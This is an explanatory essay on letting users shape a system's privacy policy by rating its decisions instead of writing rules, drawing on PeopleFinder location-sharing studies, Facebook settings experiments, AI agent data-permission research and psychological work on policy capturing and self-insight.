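# Teaching an automated system your policy by rating its decisions instead of writing rules

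## Rules, cases and ratings: what a user can tell a system

Many computer systems make decisions for one particular person. A phone shows its owner's location to some people and hides it from others, a mail filter sorts messages into the inbox or the spam folder, and a comment filter removes posts that a video maker does not want under her videos. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software, now make such decisions about personal data. An agent that books a flight, for example, has to decide whether to give the booking tool the traveller's passport number. Each of these systems needs a way to learn what its user wants. The user can write rules in advance, or she can mark which of the system's past decisions were right and let a program work out what should change.

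Researchers have compared writing rules with rating decisions since at least 2007, when they studied policies for sharing a mobile phone's location. The comparison is still unsettled for AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users, not only the product's maker, decide what an agent may do. It reports sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial agents.

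### Alice's phone

Suppose Alice has a phone that answers requests for her location. (The example follows PeopleFinder, a friend-finder application from Carnegie Mellon University.) She is happy for colleagues to find her during working hours, so she writes a rule that lets them see her location on weekdays between 9 and 5. On Wednesday morning she goes through the list of Tuesday's requests.

| Time | Who asked | What the phone did | Alice's verdict |
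|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | Bob, a colleague | showed her location | right |
| 14:40 | Carol, a colleague | showed her location | right |
| 17:20 | Bob | refused | wrong |
| 21:05 | Dan, a colleague | refused | right |

At 17:20 Bob was waiting for her outside a client's office, and she would have liked him to see that she was two streets away. The phone had applied her rule correctly, but the rule did not cover what she wanted.

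Each line of the table is a *case*, a concrete situation the system must decide, including who asks, when, and for what. A *rule* explicitly states what decision follows under certain conditions. Alice's *policy* is everything that determines what the phone decides in each situation. For now, that is her one rule and the phone's default of refusing when no rule applies.

*User-controllable Learning Of Policies* (Sadeh-Koniecpol, Kelley and colleagues, 2010), a patent application that grew out of the PeopleFinder work, defines a rule-based policy as a set of rules, each pairing a set of restrictions with a set of actions. A rule applies only if all its restrictions hold, but one applicable rule is enough for the system to act. If Alice adds the rule "family, at any time", the phone will show her location to family whenever they ask and to colleagues who ask on a weekday between 9 and 5. A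 request that fits neither rule leads to no action.

A policy can also be something other than a set of rules. A statistical model that has learned from Alice's past decisions determines what her phone does, and so does a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language that a language model applies to each new case. Both count as policies here, even when nobody could write them out as rules.

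### Labelling, rating and correcting

People who work on these systems often speak loosely of "feedback" or "examples", and this hides a difference in what the user actually does.

*Labelling* is deciding a case oneself, without seeing what the system decided. If the phone showed Alice only the facts of the 17:20 request and asked what should happen, her answer would be a label. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling system built for an experiment in which 37 people without programming experience made personal filters for YouTube comments. Participants marked each comment "Keep" or "Remove", and the filter learned from the marks. The researchers left the filter's guesses off the screen because in pilot studies the guesses had confused people more than they helped.

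*Rating* is giving a verdict, usually right or wrong, on a decision the system has already made, as Alice did on Wednesday morning. When the phone has only two options, a rating implies a label. If refusing Bob was wrong, showing him the location would have been right. This no longer holds when there is a third option. The patent application describes systems that can disclose the user's city but not the street address. On such a phone, rating the refusal "wrong" would leave open whether Alice wanted Bob to have the street address or only the city.

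The system's decision may also bias the user's rating of it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which data an imagined assistant could share, and included requests for data that the task did not need. When participants thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that many users believe the agent even when it is mistaken. I would not put much weight on the figure, because these participants had misjudged what the task required, and that misunderstanding alone would produce the same result.

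*Correcting* means changing the rule behind the decision. Alice could move the end of her working day from 17:00 to 18:00. Her rating concerned one request from one person, but this edit opens an extra hour five days a week to every colleague, including Dan, and decides cases she has never looked at. The rating also doesn't determine which edit to make. She could extend the hours for everybody, for Bob alone, or only on Tuesdays, or she could let in anyone who has a meeting with her in the calendar. Any of these would have let Bob through at 17:20, but they would lead to very different decisions on later requests.

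Sadeh (2008), in *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Preferences in a Friend Finder Application*, imagined a dialogue in which a user corrects a policy after a single bad decision. The user, Eric, asks why Bob could not see Eric's location, and learns that Bob is a colleague and that so far only friends have access. Eric considers giving access to all his colleagues, but is reminded that he once denied it to a colleague named Steve, and decides to give it only to his superiors. A program given only his complaint about Bob would not have arrived at that rule.

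Eric's last remark is an example of *richer feedback*, which is anything a user tells the system beyond whether a decision was right or wrong, such as a reason, a relevant feature, a correction or a proposed rule. A feature, as Wang and colleagues use the term, is an attribute of a case that a learning program uses to predict the decision. "It matters whether we have a meeting" names a feature, but the program must still learn how much the meeting matters. "Show my location to anyone I am about to meet" is a rule and settles the decision directly. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues also allow users to give a score (from 1 to 10 for each decision in their firewall example), write free text, or name the action they would have preferred. Naming the preferred action would remove the ambiguity about city and street.

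### The feedback loop

Ratings have an effect only as part of a loop, which the patent application describes in some detail. Alice's 17:20 request can illustrate the loop.

The system decides each request according to the policy in force at the time, then logs the details of the case and the action it took. Because the log keeps these details, a program can later run a different policy on the same request and check whether that policy would have let Bob through. An old rating is therefore still useful after Alice changes her rules.

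Next, the system shows the user the logged decisions. She can give feedback only on the decisions she sees. If Alice's phone notified her only when somebody had seen her location, for example, she could not object to a refusal. In PeopleFinder, users could look through the history of requests and ask which rule had led to a disclosure or why the system had denied a request.

Most people will rate some decisions and skip the rest, so a designer has to choose what a skipped decision means. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest that a program could treat silence as implicit feedback with its own weight. But Alice may have skipped a decision either because she thought it was fine or because she had stopped reading.

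Finally the policy changes, and designs differ in how this happens. In the usual design, a learning program absorbs the ratings and adjusts the policy directly. *User-controllable learning of security and privacy policies* (2008), a conference paper, describes this as a "black box" that takes over the whole policy and severely restricts how the user can manipulate it. The paper presents an alternative in which the program uses the ratings to find small changes to the existing rules and suggests them to the user. Alice might see a proposal to extend her hours to 6, which she can accept, reject or alter. She can also edit the rules by hand at any time, which helps when her wishes change abruptly. If she goes on holiday, for example, a program that learns from ratings would have to make several mistakes before it detected the change.

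The loop then starts again with the new policy. Wang and colleagues describe much the same cycle for interactive machine learning in general, where users train a model through repeated small inputs. Users look at the model's outputs, give it feedback, and then decide whether to continue by assessing its overall performance, which is harder than it sounds.

### How good is a policy?

The obvious measure is *policy accuracy*, the share of a policy's decisions that the user judges right. On Tuesday, Alice's phone got three of its four decisions right. Four cases are too few to judge the policy by, so suppose she reviews 100 requests, of which she wanted the phone to allow 90 and refuse 10.

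| | Alice wanted it allowed | Alice wanted it refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone allowed it | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Phone refused it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The phone got 78 + 8 = 86 decisions right, so its policy accuracy is 86%. A policy that always allows requests, whatever their details, would score 90% with no learning. By accuracy alone it is the better policy, although it shows Alice's location to everyone she wanted to keep out.

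Two further measures show the difference. They come from the study of filters, which remove unwanted items from a stream. On Alice's phone, a refusal counts as a removal. *Precision* is the share of removed items that the user wanted removed. The phone refused 20 requests and Alice agreed with 8 of these refusals, so its precision is 8/20, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of the items the user wanted removed that the filter did remove. Alice wanted 10 requests refused and the phone refused 8 of them, so its recall is 80%. "Always allow" refuses nothing, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

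Which policy Alice should prefer depends on how much each kind of mistake bothers her. The phone in the table wrongly refused 12 requests and wrongly allowed 2, while "always allow" would wrongly allow 10 and refuse none. If one unwanted disclosure bothers her *w* times as much as one wrongful refusal, the phone's mistakes are as bad as 12 + 2*w* wrongful refusals, and those of "always allow" are as bad as 10*w*. The phone is better for her if *w* is greater than 1.5. Many people would surely set *w* higher than that for their location, because they cannot take it back once somebody has seen it.

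Real data are lopsided too. In the comment study, each participant first labelled 100 comments, which served as the answer key for every filter that participant later built. On average, participants kept 65 comments and removed 35, so a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported precision and recall alongside accuracy partly for this reason.

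Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would let an AI agent share a given piece of data. They tested it on 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were permissions and 2,319 were refusals. The model was 85.1% accurate. Always granting permission would have been about 69% accurate, so the model improved on that baseline by about 16 percentage points.

They also reported a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%, but they counted granted permissions, not refusals, as the thing to detect. The precision therefore means that when the model granted access, the user had granted it too in 92.8% of cases. These figures imply that the model would have shared data against the user's wishes roughly 350 times and withheld it against the user's wishes roughly 780 times. If we count refusals instead, as with Alice's phone, the same model's precision drops to about 72%, so a precision figure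 is hard to interpret unless we know which decision it refers to.

The most extreme case now may be coding agents, which ask the user for permission before they run commands. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A program that approved everything would match their decisions 97% of the time. Anthropic, explaining why it made a more automatic mode the default, thinks most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but also that manual review can become a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that systems that learn from past approvals could wrongly treat it as preference. A hurried approval is weaker evidence of preference than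 a rating someone gives when looking back over the day's decisions.

Using policy accuracy as the measure also means choosing to treat the user's decisions as correct. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether participants had shared exactly the data that the researchers had determined each task needed. No participant did this for every item, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. A policy could match such a user's decisions perfectly and still share more data than necessary. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the policy is meant to follow the user's decisions or to protect the user.

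Specifying a policy accurately also takes time and attention. In 2008, Sadeh asked whether technology can help users specify their policies more accurately, and how accuracy trades off against the burden on them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines this question for agents by comparing rules that users write themselves with approval of each action and with automated review. The study measures the burden by the number of permission prompts and the total time people spent intervening. It also checks whether the agent finished its task and whether the user's settings blocked actions beyond the original request.

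The user's understanding of the finished system is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues asked participants to explain two mistakes their own filter had made, one comment it had wrongly removed and one it had wrongly kept. A comparison of written rules with rated decisions therefore has to cover how accurate the resulting policy is, how much effort it takes, and how far the user can still understand and control the result. The same method may not do best on all three. For example, Alice could end up with a phone that is nearly always right and still have no idea what it will do when a new manager asks for her location on a Saturday.

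## How accurately people write their own rules

Norman Sadeh and his colleagues built PeopleFinder, the application that the example of Alice's phone is based on, partly to learn how well ordinary people can write a policy. They tested it first in a laboratory and then in three field pilots. Sadeh, Hong and colleagues published the results in the journal article *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a Mobile Social Networking Application* (2008), and Sadeh gave further figures in talks.

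### The laboratory study

Nineteen people each wrote rules for sharing their location and then went through 30 scenarios (45 for the last four participants), for a total of 630 decisions. Each scenario was an imagined request for the participant's location, adapted to their own circumstances. Participants said whether they were satisfied with what their rules would do, and they could revise the rules as they went along.

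The rules that participants wrote at the start gave satisfactory decisions in 59% of the scenarios. The rules as they stood when each scenario came up, including any revisions made by then, gave satisfactory decisions in 65%. When the researchers ran each person's finished rules on every scenario, the figure was 70%. The last figure somewhat overstates the rules' accuracy, because participants had revised them in response to some of the same scenarios. Even so, for someone with 30 scenarios, the improvement from 59% to 70% amounts to about three more satisfactory decisions.

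Participants took a little over five minutes on average to write their first rules. Sadeh reports that later changes took an average of 101 seconds, for a total of about seven minutes, while the journal article gives a total of nearly eight. The standard deviation for the changes was 110 seconds, more than the average, so some participants must have revised a lot and others hardly at all.

Sadeh (2009), in *User-Controllable Security & Privacy*, plotted each participant's accuracy against the number of rules they had written and the time they had spent, and found only a slight correlation with either. He concluded that neither the interface nor a lack of effort was to blame for poor accuracy. The plots only weakly support the conclusion about effort. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate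 benefit from extra work. People with complicated wishes also have more reason to write many rules and take their time, so effort could help every participant and still show little correlation with accuracy across the group.

The researchers then tried a method that needs no written rules. For each new scenario, a nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar scenarios that the same person has already judged, and makes the decision that person wanted in those cases. If Alice objected when the phone refused Bob at 17:20 on Tuesday, the program would probably let him through at 17:30 on Thursday. The program was 82% accurate, compared with 70% for the participants' final rules.

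The comparison favours the program in one respect. The researchers scored both methods against verdicts that participants gave in a single sitting, and the program learned from verdicts of the same kind. If a participant was in a cautious mood, it affected both the program's training examples and its test, whereas she had written her first rules before she saw any scenario. The program also needed her to judge a few dozen cases, and the seven or eight minutes do not measure how long that would take someone with no rules to write.

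### The audit screen and the field pilots

In the pilots people used PeopleFinder on their laptops and phones, and real acquaintances asked where they were. Users could look back over these requests on an audit screen, which named the rule behind each decision and asked whether the user was satisfied. This gave the researchers their accuracy figures and the learning program its training data. It also gave users a chance to notice that a rule did something they had not intended. (Whether such rule explanations help people in general is a separate matter, which has its own section below.)

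More than 60 people actively used the application across the three pilots. The detailed results cover the 12 whose location others requested most often, who received 1,314 requests in total, about 110 each. These users were satisfied with 79% of the system's decisions, which leaves roughly 275 that they would have made differently.

The researchers also trained a random forest on the users' feedback. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the requester is a colleague or whether it is after six. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest decides by majority vote. According to the chart Sadeh presented, the forest was 91% accurate, so it would have made fewer than half as many mistakes as the users' own rules.

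| Setting | What decided the requests | Decisions the user judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | First rules, on all scenarios | 59% |
| Laboratory | Rules as they stood at each scenario | 65% |
| Laboratory | Final rules, on all scenarios | 70% |
| Laboratory | Nearest-neighbour program | 82% |
| Field, 12 most active users | Rules in force at each request | 79% |
| Field, 12 most active users | Random forest | 91% |

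A learning program should work best for the 12 most active users, because they supplied the most data. Their results are weak evidence of how well it would work for somebody who gets five requests a month and rates two of them. Neither learning program gave users rules they could read. The group addressed this problem with the method of suggested rule changes mentioned earlier, which it named user-controllable policy learning.

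### Why the field figure was higher

The 65% field figure is the one to compare with the laboratory figure, since both measure the rules in force when each request came up. Users' rules did 14 percentage points better in the field. The two settings differed in at least five ways, any of which could have contributed.

- Field users had the audit screen and could correct their rules over a longer period. Sadeh notes that the 79% "includes benefits of auditing".
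- Their requests were real. A mistake could expose them to somebody they wanted to avoid, which is a good reason to take care over the rules.
- Real requests probably come from the same few people at similar times, and one good rule can then settle dozens of them. The laboratory scenarios may have been more varied.
- The field result covers only the most active users. Somebody whose rules worked badly may have lost interest in the application and dropped out of the count.
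- The laboratory study came early in the project, and the software may have improved in the meantime.

All of these changed together, so the data don't show how much of the 14 points each one accounts for. To measure the effect of the audit screen, for instance, the researchers would have had to give it to only some of the users in the same pilot.

The group later ran an experiment of that kind with 56 Facebook users, some of whom could see a history of requests for their location. Sadeh concludes that the history made people more comfortable and led them to share more, though selectively. About 77% of those who had the history wanted to keep it, and 83% of those without it said they would like to have it. These results don't show how much of the 79% came from auditing.

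### Rules that loosened over time

Ten of the 12 field users relaxed their rules as the pilots went on. The researchers applied each user's final rules to the logged requests and counted how many decisions changed. For most users, the changes were mainly from refusal to disclosure. Sadeh says that people generally come to allow more requests "but in an increasingly selective way", and that their policies grow more complex as they gain experience.

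One explanation is that people began cautiously and relaxed when nothing bad happened. In that case, some of the early rules accurately stated what people wanted at the time, and their wishes changed afterwards. If Alice refuses her colleagues in the first week and accepts them in the sixth, her first-week rule will then look like a mistake, although it was correct when she wrote it.

The application's design also encouraged looser policies. PeopleFinder refused every request unless a rule allowed it, and users could not write rules that denied requests. Adding a rule could therefore never tighten a policy, and users could do that only by deleting or narrowing existing rules. A user who starts with two rules and adds whatever she finds missing will loosen her policy even if her attitude to privacy never changes. With 12 users and no comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the loosening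 came from changing attitudes and how much from the rule language.

### How much of the error is the user's?

The rules people wrote were often wrong by their own later verdicts. Sadeh concludes that "people are not good at specifying their policies", but the errors could also come from the rule language, since people can only write rules that it allows.

Suppose Alice wants colleagues to see her location only when she is on her way to meet them, and that 30 of 100 requests from colleagues fit that description. A language with conditions for people and hours cannot express this. If the meetings happen at no particular time, the best she can do is refuse all 100 requests, which is right 70% of the time. If the rules she actually writes are right 65% of the time, her total error is 35 points, but 30 of those points would remain however well she wrote. In general, if *A* is the accuracy of a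 user's rules and *A\** is the accuracy of the best policy that the language can express for that user, then

100% − *A* = (100% − *A\**) + (*A\** − *A*)

The rule language causes an error of 100% − *A\**, and the person using it causes the remaining *A\** − *A*. The PeopleFinder studies measured *A* but not *A\**.

Exceptions are especially awkward to write in a language that has only "allow" rules. To allow everyone at work except Dan, Alice has to create a group containing everybody else and add each new colleague by hand. If she forgets one, the phone will refuse a request she wanted it to allow.

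Sadeh's group estimated the limits of different rule languages in a separate simulation, using a week of phone location data from 30 people and their sharing preferences. For each language, the researchers worked out the best policy it could express, separately for requests from friends, family, the university community and anyone at all. The simplest language was a black list, which only lets users name people to refuse. The others added conditions on location, time or both. The researchers counted a wrongful disclosure as five times as bad as a wrongful refusal (*w* = 5 in the earlier example) and assumed perfectly rational users who make full use of the language.

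Sadeh concludes that black lists capture only a small fraction of the situations people care about, and that time and location are both important. A richer language allows a more accurate policy, but users need more rules to reach the best possible one, and he points out that real users are not fully rational. Even the richest language in the simulation had no condition for what a person is doing or who is with them, though Sadeh lists both among the things that affect people's willingness to share.

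With a weight of five, the direction in which the rules went wrong matters a great deal. Sadeh observes that users of location sharing tend to err on the safe side. If the 12 field users did too, their rules served them better than one would conclude from the 79% figure, but the application was less useful to their friends.

The verdicts are another source of error. A laboratory scenario contains only a few facts, and the participant has to imagine the rest. If Alice is told only that Bob is asking at 17:20, she might well say no, although she would say yes if she knew he was waiting outside her client's office. If one verdict in ten were wrong in this way, at random, a perfect policy would score only 90%, and a policy that is actually right 70% of the time would score 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Some of the rules' apparent inaccuracy could therefore come from errors in the verdicts.

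None of the published accuracy figures is compared with a trivial baseline, such as allowing or refusing every request, and for the laboratory study this may be the most serious gap. For any given person, one of those two policies must be right at least half the time. The participants' first rules, at 59%, were therefore at most nine points more accurate than the better of the two, and may have been worse. If the field users wanted about 80% of their requests granted, allowing every request would have been as accurate as their own rules, and the random forest would have improved on it by 11 points. Sadeh remarks that it is hard to find a good default policy "beyond just denying all requests", so the group had evidently thought about such defaults, and it would have been useful to report the accuracy of denying everything alongside the 59%.

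The samples are also small, and the field participants had chosen to use a location-sharing application when few others did, so it would be rash to assume that the 79% figure holds for other populations. The evidence for a gap between rules and learning is somewhat stronger, because the gap is about 12 points in both settings. But the two programs could learn directly from verdicts that the rule writers could use only by editing their rules by hand.

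### File permissions and Facebook photos

In PeopleFinder, participants had to work out both what they wanted and how to express it. Participants who are given a goal only have to work out how to express it. Maxion and Reeder (2005) studied people setting file permissions in Windows XP, which determine who may open or change a file. In their patent application, Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues describe test users' accuracy with the Windows XP interface as very low, which they interpret as a gap between the policies people intended and the ones they expressed.

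In *Oops, I Did It Again*, Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011) examined the same gap on Facebook. They had 33 students and graduates of Brown University use their own profiles in a laboratory, while a hidden program intercepted the connection so that their real profiles didn't change. Participants imagined that they had graduated and joined a start-up where some of their co-workers were also Facebook friends or members of the Brown network.

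In the scenario for one task, participants had left work early, pretending to be ill, to go to a party. They were to share the party photos with friends and other people from Brown, but not with anyone at Conglomi. In another, they had photos of a recruitment meeting and were to share them only with people in both Brown and Conglomi. The instructions said that they could lose their jobs if the wrong people saw either set of photos.

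Facebook's settings at the time could not express either policy exactly. A user could tick the networks that should see her photos, but leaving a network unticked did not exclude its members. If she ticked Brown for the party photos, a co-worker who had also studied there would see them. If she ticked both networks for the recruitment photos, everybody in either one could see them. The researchers therefore accepted cautious workarounds as correct, such as sharing the party photos only with friends and blocking the five co-workers on the friends list by name.

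On their first attempt, 11 of the 33 participants got the party settings right, and 16 got the recruitment settings right. These proportions are not comparable with PeopleFinder's percentages, because Egelman and colleagues asked whether a whole policy was correct, so a participant who hid the photos from all but one co-worker counted as having failed. They had also picked the tasks to expose weaknesses in the settings. The results do show that people make mistakes even when told exactly what the policy should achieve. Of the 22 who got the party settings wrong, 15 made the same mistake. They shared with friends and Brown, left Conglomi unticked, and apparently assumed that this kept Conglomi out. Eight of the 15 also typed in the names of their Conglomi friends to block them, but this did not block co-workers from Brown who were not their friends.

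Participants in this experiment and a second one were also more than 3.5 times as likely to share too much as too little, whereas PeopleFinder's users more often shared too little. The defaults probably explain much of the difference. PeopleFinder refused requests unless a rule allowed them, so an omission hid information, while an omission on Facebook usually exposed it.

In the second experiment, with 40 new participants, Egelman and colleagues gave half of them a new settings screen in place of Facebook's. It showed friends, Brown and Conglomi as three overlapping circles, and participants could allow or deny each region, starting from a default of deny. Eighteen of 20 got the party settings right with the new screen, compared with 8 of 20 with Facebook's. When the task was to share photos with everyone at Conglomi, 14 succeeded with the new screen and 4 with Facebook's. Across all four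 tasks, participants made 27 wrong policies with the new screen and 49 with the old one, a reduction of nearly half. This is evidence against the idea that the interface hardly matters, although Sadeh's claim concerned a different application.

The circles did not significantly improve results on the recruitment task (12 correct against 10), although one click on the right region would have set the policy correctly. On the easiest task, sharing reunion photos with friends and people from Brown, only 9 of 20 succeeded with either screen. Most of those who failed had picked a preset such as "friends" and never opened the detailed settings. The researchers suspect that participants took less care than they would in real life and that the true error rate is lower.

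Their first experiment had tested a simpler remedy. It kept Facebook's screen but checked the settings when the participant tried to save them. If anyone belonged to both a ticked network and an unticked one, a warning listed those people. One group saw only this warning and could go back and edit. For another group, the warning also let participants allow or deny access to the people listed. A control group saw no warning.

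| Participants with correct settings | No warning (13 people) | Warning only (11 people) | Warning with choices (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, first attempt | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Party, final | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Recruitment, first attempt | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Recruitment, final | 7 | 5 | 6 |

On the party task, the warning alone helped none of the seven people who saw it. Four changed nothing, two made changes that did not fix the problem, and one replaced correct settings with wrong ones. When the warning came with choices, all five participants who had wrong settings when they saw it corrected them. The groups are tiny, but the difference is statistically significant. On the recruitment task, neither kind of warning helped much, because both checked for a different misunderstanding from the one that caused most of the errors there.

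The version with choices worked by changing what participants had to do. To repair the settings after a plain warning, they had to understand how Facebook combined networks and then find a setting that produced the right result. When the warning offered choices, they only had to look at a few co-workers' pictures and decide whether those people should see the party photos. The program then worked out what these decisions about particular cases meant for the policy.

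## Why people may judge cases better than they state rules

In the 1960s, psychologists began comparing how experts such as stockbrokers and clinicians decided particular cases with how the same experts described their policies, and the two often didn't match.

### Recovering a policy from judgements

Psychologists call their standard method *policy capturing*. A judge scores many cases, each described by the same few facts, or *cues*, and a statistical program estimates how much each cue affected the scores. In the simplest version, the program fits the formula

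*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ + error

Here *J* is the judge's score for a case, the *x*'s are the values of the cues and the *w*'s are their weights. The formula usually also includes a constant, which is the score when every cue is zero. The program picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The researcher also asks the judge how much each cue mattered and compares the answers with the recovered weights.

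Suppose Alice rates eight imaginary requests for her location from people at her company on a scale from 0 (certainly refuse) to 10 (certainly show). The requests differ in three cues.

| In her team? | Working hours? | Meeting with her within the hour? | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 7 |
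| yes | no | yes | 6 |
| no | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |

Because each combination appears exactly once, the weight of a cue is the difference between the average with it and the average without it. The four requests with a meeting average 7.5 and the four without average 2.5, so the meeting has a weight of 5. The same calculation gives 2 for working hours and 1 for being in her team. When Alice is asked to divide 100 points among the cues, her division doesn't match these weights.

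| Cue | Weight Alice states | Weight recovered from her scores |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 50% | 25% |
| In her team | 30% | 12.5% |
| Meeting within the hour | 20% | 62.5% |

Her stated weights give 80 points to a team member who asks during working hours without a meeting, and 20 to somebody from another team who is about to meet her in the evening. But she scored those two requests 3 and 7, so a phone that followed her stated weights would put them in the wrong order.

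The recovered weights can be wrong too. With a constant of 1, they miss each of Alice's eight scores by one point. She may have been a little careless, or the cues may combine in a way that the formula leaves out. She would have to score the same requests again to find out which. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who used 11 factors to rate the growth potential of stocks. Both did a substantial amount of "configural" processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the values of others. Birnbaum (1976) found that people's intuitive predictions did not fit a simple sum either, since a cue had less effect when more cues were available. The weight of a meeting might therefore shrink if Alice's phone also showed her where the other person was.

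If nearly everyone who asks during working hours also has a meeting with Alice, it is hard to tell from her log of real requests which of the two mattered to her. Asking her about imaginary requests in which the two vary independently solves this, but she may never get such requests.

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes tests of self-knowledge as comparing two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one by using statistics and one by asking her. An error in either attempt will produce a mismatch, even if she knows her own policy perfectly.

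### Do people know their own weights?

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers who assessed stocks. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the judges had poor insight into their own judgments, and that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between the weights judges said they gave each factor and the weights recovered from their decisions.

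Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought this assessment was fair, but were struck that almost all the studies had also found some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training, since a clinician who has learned that a high score on a certain scale indicates severe illness can repeat this without having observed her own thinking.

They also claimed more generally that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people work out a plausible reason, much as a stranger would. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked directly.

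Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's accounts of their own judgements with strangers' predictions. Participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had affected them. Strangers who had not read the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions. For intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the strangers' predictions correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, participants' reports were almost useless, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the strangers' predictions were about as accurate.

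Critics replied the following year that the theory as stated could not be falsified and that the statistical tests were inappropriate. They argued that a reanalysis of the Bellows experiment showed clear evidence that participants did have access to their own thinking. The experiment was a weak test of individual self-knowledge. Each participant read only one version of the application, so the researchers knew only how a fact affected the average participant. Someone who correctly noticed that the coffee put her off would count as mistaken if it had not put off the others. Each correlation was also calculated from only five facts, so it had to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

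The best recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between pairs of films, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

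About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those participants excluded. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer the weights from a participant's choices, and these observers did worse than the participants themselves, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This gap is hard to explain if people know their own minds only by inference from their choices, as a stranger would. They also found that only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes the way older studies had assumed everyone did, so some of the poor self-insight in those studies may have come from fitting the wrong formula.

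A person writing rules for a new phone has a harder task than these participants did. They reported their weights right after making 100 choices, and the researchers had given them the nine attributes and told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Alice writes her first rule before she has seen any requests, and she has to think of the relevant attributes herself. She may not think of meetings, yet know very well that they matter to her once somebody mentions them. PeopleFinder's gap between rules and verdicts could therefore arise even among people with good introspection.

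### Recognising a policy

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found in a 1989 study, and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), that people who described their policy poorly could often still pick it out from a set that included other people's. Few people have practice describing a policy by dividing 100 points among cues. Recognizing a policy is easier, because the judge only has to compare a finished description with what she remembers of her decisions.

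*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment in which 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own policy among descriptions of their own and their colleagues' prescribing. Some descriptions came from what the doctors had said about themselves, and others came from a statistical analysis of their decisions. The doctors were no better at identifying their stated policies than the statistical ones, even though they had supplied the stated ones themselves. This comparison does not show how well they did with either kind, but it is evidence against treating a person's own description as the more authentic version of her policy.

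This is encouraging for a system that suggests rule changes. Alice might never think of writing "show my location to anyone I am meeting within the hour", but she might agree immediately when her phone suggests it. User-controllable policy learning relies on this kind of agreement.

But a single proposal with an "accept" button doesn't let Alice compare several policies, as a recognition test would. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, she may accept a rule because it sounds like one people would typically have. She believes that working hours matter most, so a proposal to extend them to 18:00 would sound right to her, although hours affected her scores much less than meetings did.

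The phone could instead show Alice two proposals side by side, with past requests on which they differ. One request might be from Carol, who asked at 17:40 with no meeting planned, and another from a client's assistant who was due to meet Alice at 19:00. Alice would decide these two cases and accept the proposal that matched her decisions. None of the experiments above tested such a screen, so its advantage is inferred from laboratory judgements about roommates, stocks, homes and patients, which are a different kind of decision.

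### When the verdicts are unreliable

The stocking study is also a problem for ratings. The passers-by were judging particular cases, which people are supposed to be good at, but their choices depended on where the stockings lay, which was irrelevant. A program that learned from those choices would recommend whichever pair lay on the right. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who noticed such an effect would try to overcome it, so the choices reflected an influence that the choosers themselves would have rejected.

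In another of their experiments, participants watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. They denied that their overall liking for him had affected these ratings. Similarly, Alice's mood, or the request she looked at just before, could affect her verdict on Dan without her knowing.

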